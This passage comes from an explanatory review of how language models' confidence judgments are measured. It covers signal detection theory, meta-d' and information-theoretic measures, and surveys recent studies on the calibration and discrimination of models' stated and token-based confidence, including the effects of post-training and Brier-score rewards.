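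Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two abilities. Suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some internal evidence, a single number $x$. For negative sentences, $x$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and for positive sentences it follows the same distribution shifted upward. The model answers "positive" when $x$ is above some cutoff, the criterion. The distance between the averages of the two distributions, called $d'$ ("d-prime"), measures the model's skill. It can be estimated from the answers:

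$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

If $H$ is 0.84 and $F$ is 0.16, then $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model with the same evidence but a stronger tendency to answer "positive" might have an $H$ of 0.977 and an $F$ of 0.5. Its $d'$ would also be about 2, but if half the sentences were positive, its accuracy would be 74% instead of 84%. The theory therefore measures skill by $d'$ rather than accuracy.

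The theory also predicts how well an ideal observer could judge its own answers. If the observer has no preference for either answer, its best guide to correctness is the distance of $x$ from the criterion. Such an observer gets 69% of answers right and has an AUROC of about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1, 84% and 0.80 when $d'$ is 2, and 93% and 0.90 when $d'$ is 3. All three observers use their evidence perfectly, so their AUROCs differ only because their skill differs.

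In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-$d'$, a measure that works backward from confidence ratings to $d'$. For a given tendency to prefer one answer, each value of $d'$ implies a particular curve of hit rates and false-alarm rates for an ideal observer's confidence. Researchers find the curve that best fits the observed confidence ratings. The $d'$ that implies this curve is meta-$d'$, the skill an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings.

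Since meta-$d'$ and $d'$ are in the same units, researchers can divide meta-$d'$ by $d'$. A ratio of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as an ideal observer's confidence would at the same level of skill. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence judgment. The ratio can exceed 1, for example when people notice a slip just after pressing the wrong button.

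### Three language models on two-choice tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence or phrase was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, which was true in half the trials. Each trial was a new conversation in which the model gave its answer and a confidence from 1 to 5 together. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

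| Task | Model | $d'$ | meta-$d'$ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
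| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine ratios were below 1, from about 0.65 to 0.90. The ratio is most useful for comparing the same model on different tasks. GPT-5's ratio was nearly the same on tone as on speech or writing, but its $d'$ fell from 3.24 to 2.31 and its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.73. The AUROC alone might suggest that GPT-5 was worse at judging its own answers on speech or writing. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and $d'$ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

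When the models did the same task, AUROC and the ratio mostly led to the same conclusions about which was better. To show that the measures can conflict, Servajean and Servajean compared DeepSeek on tone with Mistral on speech or writing. DeepSeek's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.80 against 0.67), but Mistral's was closer to the best possible for its skill (ratio of 0.77 against 0.69). This is one chosen example, and it varies both the model and the task, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

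Skill may not fully explain the gap in AUROC. The models used the whole confidence scale only when judging tone, and on the other tasks Mistral mostly used two of the five levels. Using fewer levels would have produced many ties and lowered AUROC. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.73. An ideal observer with the same meta-$d'$ of 2.00 would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if it could use any number as its confidence.

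On the tone task, DeepSeek and Mistral were right less than half the time when they chose the lowest confidence level, so the opposite answers would have been right more often. These cases made up fewer than 2% of trials, and the theory can explain them by the positions of the models' cutoffs for answers and for confidence. Still, they are a small exception to the idea that anyone who can tell that one of two options is wrong will switch to the other.

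In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so on every task. The criterion, which measures preference for one answer, shifted as a result, but the measure of skill, $d'$, sometimes changed too. GPT-5's $d'$ on the missing "the" task differed by 41% between the neutral prompt and one of the risk prompts.

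Wang, Wu and colleagues reported even more stable ratios in an earlier study, *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*. They tested LLaMA2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight sets of questions, which they converted to a two-choice format. With confidence based on repeated sampling, the models' average ratios were 0.38, 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. GPT-3.5's ratio stayed between 0.59 and 0.61 on all eight sets, while its AUROC varied widely. Chance alone should have produced larger differences between the sets, since the ratios in Servajean and Servajean's study have margins of error of about 0.05 or more even with 10,000 trials. The result is therefore weak evidence that the ratio removes the effect of skill.

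### How well the measures work in people

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares 17 measures using six existing datasets in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw and rated their confidence. As a basic check, Rahnev altered a few percent of the ratings, lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones, and all 17 measures fell, as they should.

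The measures differed much more in how they responded to task difficulty. AUROC was an average of 2.3 standard deviations higher on easy versions of a task than on hard ones. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ slightly overcorrected for difficulty and was 0.18 standard deviations lower on the easy versions. The difference, meta-$d'$ minus $d'$, overcorrected more and was 0.58 standard deviations lower. Rahnev concludes that the ratio is still a good default and that no other measure is clearly better.

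Rahnev also tested the effect of higher ratings overall by recoding the same ratings toward the top or bottom of the scale. With higher ratings, AUROC rose by about half a standard deviation and the ratio by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although Fleming and Lau had described AUROC as free of this kind of bias. The proof that rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged still holds, but it requires that different confidences stay different. On a scale with only a few levels, a shift toward the top can give the same rating to answers that once had different ratings.

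The ratio becomes unstable when $d'$ is close to zero, so Rahnev recommends tasks on which $d'$ is above 1, or accuracy above about 69%. It also varies from day to day. When 70 people repeated a task on six days, its reliability was only 0.42 (1 would be perfect agreement), even with 400 trials a day. AUROC was more reliable, but perhaps only because people's skill at the task was stable.

The most important warning for language models is Rahnev's advice to use a single difficulty level where possible, because mixing levels can inflate the ratio. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) illustrates the problem with an extreme case from earlier work. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses on the other 60, so that it gets 70 right. If it assigns 1 to the answers it knows and 0.5 to its guesses, its AUROC is 0.79. Under signal detection theory,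 an ideal observer with 70% accuracy would reach only about 0.67, because the theory assumes that all the questions are equally hard. The model exceeds this ideal just by separating the questions it knows from those it doesn't. The sentences in Servajean and Servajean's tasks presumably also varied in difficulty, so Mistral's ratio of 0.90 on tone may overstate how close it came to the ideal.

### Open-ended questions

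Most of the measures Rahnev tested, including meta-$d'$, apply only to two-choice tasks. A model asked for the capital of Australia can choose from a vast number of possible answers, so there are no two kinds of question for $d'$ to compare. Researchers can instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds. Cacioli (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ would then both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio would be close to 1 however good the confidence was. Cacioli had used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew those results.

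The replacement comes from Dayan and uses information theory. It starts with the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain someone would be about whether an answer is right if they knew only the base rate. In bits, this is:

$$h(b) = -b\log_2 b - (1-b)\log_2(1-b)$$

Entropy is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are. Learning the model's confidence in an answer usually reduces this uncertainty, and the average reduction is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. Dividing by the original entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

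$$\frac{h(b) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,h(s_k)}{h(b)}$$

For predictors A, B and C, the base rate is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.881 bits. A gives every answer the same confidence, so it removes none of this uncertainty and scores 0. C removes all of it and scores 1. B's two groups have success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, with entropies of 0.469 and 1, which average 0.734. B therefore removes 0.147 bits, or 17% of the total.

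Dayan works through an example in which a person judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. The person was right on 415 of the 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of the 578 low-confidence trials, or 855 of 998 overall. Knowing the person's confidence removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, or about 16%. The same data give an AUROC of 0.73, so a low percentage on this measure can go with fairly good discrimination.

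The numerator is closely related to resolution. Replacing the Brier score's squared penalty with a logarithmic one turns the uncertainty term into the entropy and resolution into the mutual information. Like resolution, the measure ranks D above E, with scores of 0.20 and 0.12. It also ignores direction, because it doesn't assume that the confidence levels have any order, as *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* notes. A predictor that assigns 0.1 to right answers and 0.9 to wrong ones would therefore get a perfect score. Mutual information, like ECE, tends to be too high with small samples. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidences among the answers many times and subtracting the average result.

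The main limitation is that dividing by the entropy doesn't remove the effect of skill. In Dayan's calculations, the confidence of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 removes only about 0.05 of the 0.89 bits (6%) of uncertainty about whether its answer is right, and a more skilled ideal observer's confidence removes a larger share. Dayan also proposes dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same $d'$ would have. This does correct for skill, but it again requires a two-choice task. When Cacioli applied the entropy version to four open models, it ranked them in the same order as AUROC. Servajean and Servajean advise caution in comparing models of different skill where meta-$d'$ does not apply, as in most tests with open-ended questions.

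## How language models score on the two properties

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and in their P(True) judgments, and that calibration improved with model size. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, but less so after post-training, which turned it into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that post-training also worsened calibration in six recent open models.

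Those results concern calibration. Many experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure discrimination on the same answers, and the two often come apart.

### All four combinations in one experiment

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) came close to producing all four combinations of good or poor calibration with good or poor discrimination from a single set of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and becomes more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested the model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model got 63% right, so always predicting 0.63 would give a Brier score of 0.23.

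| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The stated confidence was not calibrated and did not discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 37% of them wrong would get the same scores.

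The token probabilities were almost as overconfident, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than anything else in the table. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it is nearly certain of each token by the time it writes the answer. The small remaining differences were still informative, as with predictor C.

The probe's ECE was much lower, but its AUROC was barely above chance and its Brier score was slightly worse than a constant prediction's. Only the second model was fairly good at both calibration and discrimination, and its Brier score was just 0.01 better than the constant prediction's. Some of its discrimination may have come from detecting which questions lacked a paragraph.

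### Low calibration error without discrimination

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training models to state their confidence when solving mathematics problems, and one of them produced a purer case of calibration without discrimination. With this method, a 30-billion-parameter model stated its confidence before starting each problem, and earned more reward the closer this number was to its success rate over several attempts at the same problem. On a test set of 1,000 problems, the trained model got 82.8% right with an ECE of 0.023, almost the lowest in the comparison. But its AUROC was only 0.508, and its Brier score of 0.143 was slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have scored by stating 82.8% confidence on every problem.

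Finlay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's confidence was nearly constant. Its results on other questions support this interpretation. It got 61% right on GPQA (graduate-level science), 62% on TriviaQA (trivia) and 5% on SimpleQA (obscure facts), with ECEs of 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756. When a model is overconfident throughout, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding ECE to accuracy gives an average confidence of about 0.80 on all three sets, and the figures for mathematics also fit 0.80. Apparently the model's confidence was about 80% whatever the question, so it was calibrated only where its accuracy was also about 80%. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained the same way, had an AUROC of 0.681 on the mathematics problems, so the method doesn't always have this effect.

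*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this result with a different method. Because P(True) is often better calibrated than stated confidence, the system uses P(True) to correct stated confidence as questions come in. It computes P(True) for the model's answer, adjusts it by comparison with alternative answers, and slightly changes the model to bring its stated confidence closer to the adjusted value. This requires no answer key. The method was tested on four small models with 2,000 questions about mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

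| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.251 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, but AUROC also fell in three of the four models. Gemma and Phi ended with Brier scores worse than the 0.25 that comes from predicting 0.5 for every answer. Hedna and colleagues point out that the models ended with lower ECE than the adjusted P(True) they learned from. But adjusted P(True) had a higher AUROC for all four models and a better Brier score for three, so the models did not surpass it overall.

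### Discrimination without calibration

The reverse combination is common when researchers read confidence from token probabilities. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tested five open models on seven sets of questions. For questions with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all the options. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". These are the averages over the seven sets:

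| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85% | 0.116 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 0.256 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 0.159 | 0.786 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77% | 0.111 | 0.792 |

A model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The two Gemma models had error rates of 28% and 18%, and their ECEs were not much lower. Their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well.

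Xie and colleagues found that the models' confidence tended to be near 0 or near 1. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B's confidence was below 0.1 for 25% of its answers and at least 0.9 for 69%. It got 54% of the answers right, so at least a fifth of those with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong. Rescaling the confidence values could correct much of this overconfidence, but it wouldn't change how they rank the answers.

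Dividing by the total changed discrimination considerably in some cases. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 4B's AUROC was 0.457 with the raw probability of its answer and 0.788 after the division. A poor AUROC can therefore result from how researchers extracted the confidence, even when the model's probabilities contain useful information.

A few results showed both good calibration and good discrimination. GLM-4 got 83% right on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, with an ECE of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.827. Qwen3 30B's ECE of 0.026 on grade-school mathematics is much less impressive than GLM-4's score, because it got 96% of the problems right and would have had an ECE of 0.036 just by being certain of every answer.

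*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports good discrimination and poor calibration in a much larger experiment. The experiment measured P(True) for about a million answers from ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
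|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA (regional history, geography and culture) | 51% | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.799 |
| MMMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 52% | 0.369 | 0.377 | 0.691 |
| TriviaQA | 32% | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.822 |

Always predicting the base rate would have given Brier scores of at most 0.25, 0.25 and 0.22, which is better than taking the models' probabilities at face value. The probabilities were still useful for ranking answers, as the AUROC of 0.8 shows.

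### Asking about the same answer in different ways

Yeom and colleagues also changed the language of the instruction that asked whether an answer was true, but kept the answer the same, so accuracy could not change. Average AUROC changed by at most 0.02, but average ECE changed by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets of questions. P(True) for an individual answer could change far more. One correct answer in French got a P(True) of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

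On LSQA and TriviaQA, discrimination was better when the answer was in the same language as the question or as the instruction to judge it (AUROC was about 0.02 to 0.03 higher), but calibration did not improve.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it seemed to come from the user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining. P(True) prompts often don't identify the answer as the model's own, which is a reason for caution in comparing P(True) with stated confidence.

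### Before and after solving a problem

Most of the models so far are small. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested two larger commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Before attempting a problem, each model stated how likely it was to solve it. The model then answered in a separate step, was shown its answer, and stated how likely that answer was to be right. Each cell below gives the scores for confidence before and after solving.

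| Model | Questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.209 → 0.203 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.366 → 0.330 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.469 → 0.313 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.119 → 0.114 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.231 → 0.140 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
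| | Logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.316 → 0.456 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Claude's discrimination changed most in mathematics. Before solving the problems, it was no better than chance at telling which ones it would get right (AUROC of 0.50). Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.79, and its ECE had fallen from 0.188 to 0.108. Its Brier score fell from 0.231 to 0.140, and because both sets of predictions were about the same answers, only changes in calibration and resolution could have caused this. Squaring the ECEs gives a rough estimate that better calibration accounts for about 0.02 of the fall and better resolution for the rest.

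A natural explanation is that a solution gives the model something to check, such as a step that doesn't follow. But part of the gain may come from Kale's limit of 450 tokens on the models' output, which could have cut some solutions short. An unfinished solution is easy to recognize as probably wrong.

Solving the problem first didn't always help. On logic puzzles, both of Claude's scores got worse, and Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty. On trivia, where there is little reasoning to check, confidence changed much less for both models. On mathematics and logic, GPT-5.4's AUROC was around 0.7, but its Brier scores were above 0.25 at both stages, which is worse than predicting 0.5 every time.

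Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, which made little difference to calibration in most cases. But the models were much worse at predicting their own correctness on 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local news. Before answering them, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.521, and Claude had an ECE of 0.378 and an AUROC of 0.558. Both models' predictions improved after they answered, but neither model reached an AUROC above 0.62. As Kale notes, these questions differ from the translated ones in more than their local subject matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

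In a sample of 200 wrong answers, the models were most confident in those that contained made-up facts. Their confidence in these averaged 0.84 before answering and 0.76 after. They were least confident in answers with correct facts but flawed reasoning.

### Hard and easy tests

ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of the error in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time on average. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest were underconfident.

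Tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed one in which they could vary difficulty alone. They gave models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

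Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It is largely a sign that confidence doesn't vary enough with difficulty. A model that always gives 80% confidence is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this extreme in the life-expectancy test, where its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the other models, and their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150. Both groups guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was in judging their guesses.

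If researchers sort questions by how often a model got them right, any imperfect predictor will seem overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones, even if it is calibrated overall. This statistical effect cannot explain the life-expectancy results, because each question stated the age and the margin of error, and its difficulty was calculated from life tables rather than from the model's answers.

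*Beyond Confidence* similarly reports that all 12 of its models were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. Average confidence minus accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for its GPT model, and from −0.03 (slight underconfidence) to 0.20 for its Claude model. On the standard tasks, asking models to rate their ability instead of their confidence gave a smaller gap for 11 of the 12 models.

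*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* finds that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. Models with partial or outdated memory of the facts were much more overconfident than models that had no knowledge of them or had evidence to consult.

### What ordinary post-training changes

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, this training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 63%. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. Its stated confidence was still close to certainty on every question. On six other question sets, accuracy stayed at about 54%, average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and average AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. Finlay and colleagues also found that this kind of training reduced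 discrimination. On mathematics problems, AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in their smaller model and from 0.609 to 0.528 in their larger one.

Xie and colleagues argue that the cause lies in what each kind of training optimizes. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, encourages it to match its probabilities to how often each answer occurs in the examples. Reinforcement learning keeps shifting probability toward whatever earns slightly more reward, so small advantages can grow into near certainty. They tested this by giving Qwen3 4B further training of three kinds on the same data:

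| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both properties. The evidence that the other two methods do harm is weaker than Xie and colleagues' summary suggests, because ECE fell slightly with both. They attribute this fall to the rise in accuracy. Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mostly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards. The training data covered all seven kinds of test question, including questions about whether an answer was correct, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to new tasks.

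### Rewarding models with the Brier score

Damani and colleagues proposed adding the Brier score to the reward. If $q$ is the model's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper score would have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 that the model would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

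Over many questions, the average reward is the accuracy $b$ minus the Brier score. Substituting Murphy's decomposition gives:

$$\text{average reward} = b^2 + \text{resolution} - \text{calibration term}$$

The reward therefore pays for resolution at the same rate as for calibration. Whether models actually learn both is a matter for experiment.

In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the new reward improved both properties, but mostly calibration. On HotpotQA, it gave an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.37 and 0.50 with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The calibration term accounts for nearly 0.14 of this improvement and resolution for about 0.03. On the six other sets of questions, AUROC was almost as high, at 0.68. ECE rose to 0.21, but this was still less than half the figure for the ordinary reward.

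Finlay and colleagues applied the same reward to their 30-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, ECE was 0.029 and AUROC was 0.807, compared with 0.162 and 0.528 with the ordinary reward. Here, the increase in resolution, from about zero to 0.035, improved the Brier score more than the better calibration did. On trivia, AUROC was similar, at 0.808, but ECE rose to 0.144. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, AUROC was 0.670, but the model's average confidence was around 49% when it was right only 5% of the time. The model was less accurate on graduate-level science than with the ordinary reward, getting 43% right instead of 60%.

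In Finlay and colleagues' own method, CALIBER, the model states its confidence twice. It is rewarded when its confidence before starting matches its success rate over several attempts, and when its confidence after finishing matches the correctness of its particular answer. With this method, the larger model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.025 and an AUROC of 0.731 on graduate-level science, without the same loss of accuracy, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its Brier score there was 0.205, clearly better than the 0.244 of a constant prediction. On SimpleQA, however, its ECE was still 0.399.

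Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why a model trained with a Brier reward may learn less discrimination than the reward encourages. A model can learn only from the confidence values it produces during training. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and mostly stated high values even when wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model produces it. If a model writes "30%" once in a hundred attempts, that value gets at most a hundredth of the signal it could otherwise get, however well it fits the question.

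Their evidence on whether discrimination improves is mixed. While they trained Qwen3 8B with the Brier reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Yet in their final comparison on eight mathematics tests, the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.82, against 0.72 for the original model. They may have measured AUROC on different questions during training, which could explain some of the discrepancy. On eight sets of questions outside mathematics, AUROC rose less, from 0.66 to 0.69, while ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

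Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses a wider range of confidence values. They draw 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target value. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the Brier reward gave an AUROC of 0.86 and an ECE of 0.09 on mathematics, and an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.18 on other questions.

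The fine-tuning step alone carried over less well to questions outside mathematics. It cut ECE there from 0.47 to 0.25, making the model much less overconfident. But AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well.

### Fine-tuning on several subjects

Other fine-tuning experiments have had more success with discrimination on new subjects. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state confidence that reflects how consistently they answer. They measured consistency as the share of sampled answers that matched the most common one. They converted this share into a probability using how often the model was correct at each level of consistency, then trained the model to state that probability along with its answer.

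The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's results. It trained on the first three sets of questions together, and the other three were new to it.

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
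| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On familiar subjects, both properties improved a great deal. Accuracy stayed about the same, so greater skill does not explain the higher AUROC. However, the starting point for mathematics was unusually bad. An ECE of 0.75 means that the model could have solved only about a quarter of these simple problems, perhaps because it answered without working them out.

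The gains were smaller on the new subjects. AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06, although the rise in law was not statistically significant. Calibration improved in medicine and law but seemed to get worse on common misconceptions. This could be partly because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time, so consistency is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether learning to state better probabilities helped a model compare its confidence on different questions. They showed the model two questions and asked which one it was more likely to answer correctly. If the model uses the same underlying estimates for both tasks, a model trained to state better probabilities should find these comparisons easy. But training on probabilities did not reliably improve the comparisons, and training on comparisons did not improve the probabilities.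 Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned a separate routine for each task.

Training on both tasks together improved discrimination more than training on probabilities alone. On the three new subjects combined, the AUROC for stated confidence was 0.76 rather than 0.73 for GPT-4.1 mini, and 0.74 rather than 0.70 for Llama. Joint training also made GPT-4.1 mini's choices between questions agree more closely with how consistently it answered them, but Llama's choices did not improve.

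## Telling topics apart and telling single questions apart

Suppose predictor B's two groups are school subjects. B assigns 0.9 to every geography answer and 0.5 to every chemistry answer, and the model is right at those rates. B's overall AUROC is about 0.74, which is better than many of the results in the previous section. But its AUROC within each subject is 0.5, because every answer in a subject gets the same confidence. B needs only the subject of each question and the model's accuracy in that subject to produce these scores.

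The overall figure mixes two kinds of comparison. B's ties are the pairs from the same subject, which make up 40% of the total. The rest pair a geography answer with a chemistry answer, and B ranks 90% of them correctly. In general, if a share $w$ of the pairs come from the same topic:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

For B, this is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.74. Same-topic pairs count for less when a test has more topics. With 20 topics of equal size and similar accuracy, only about one pair in 20 comes from the same topic.

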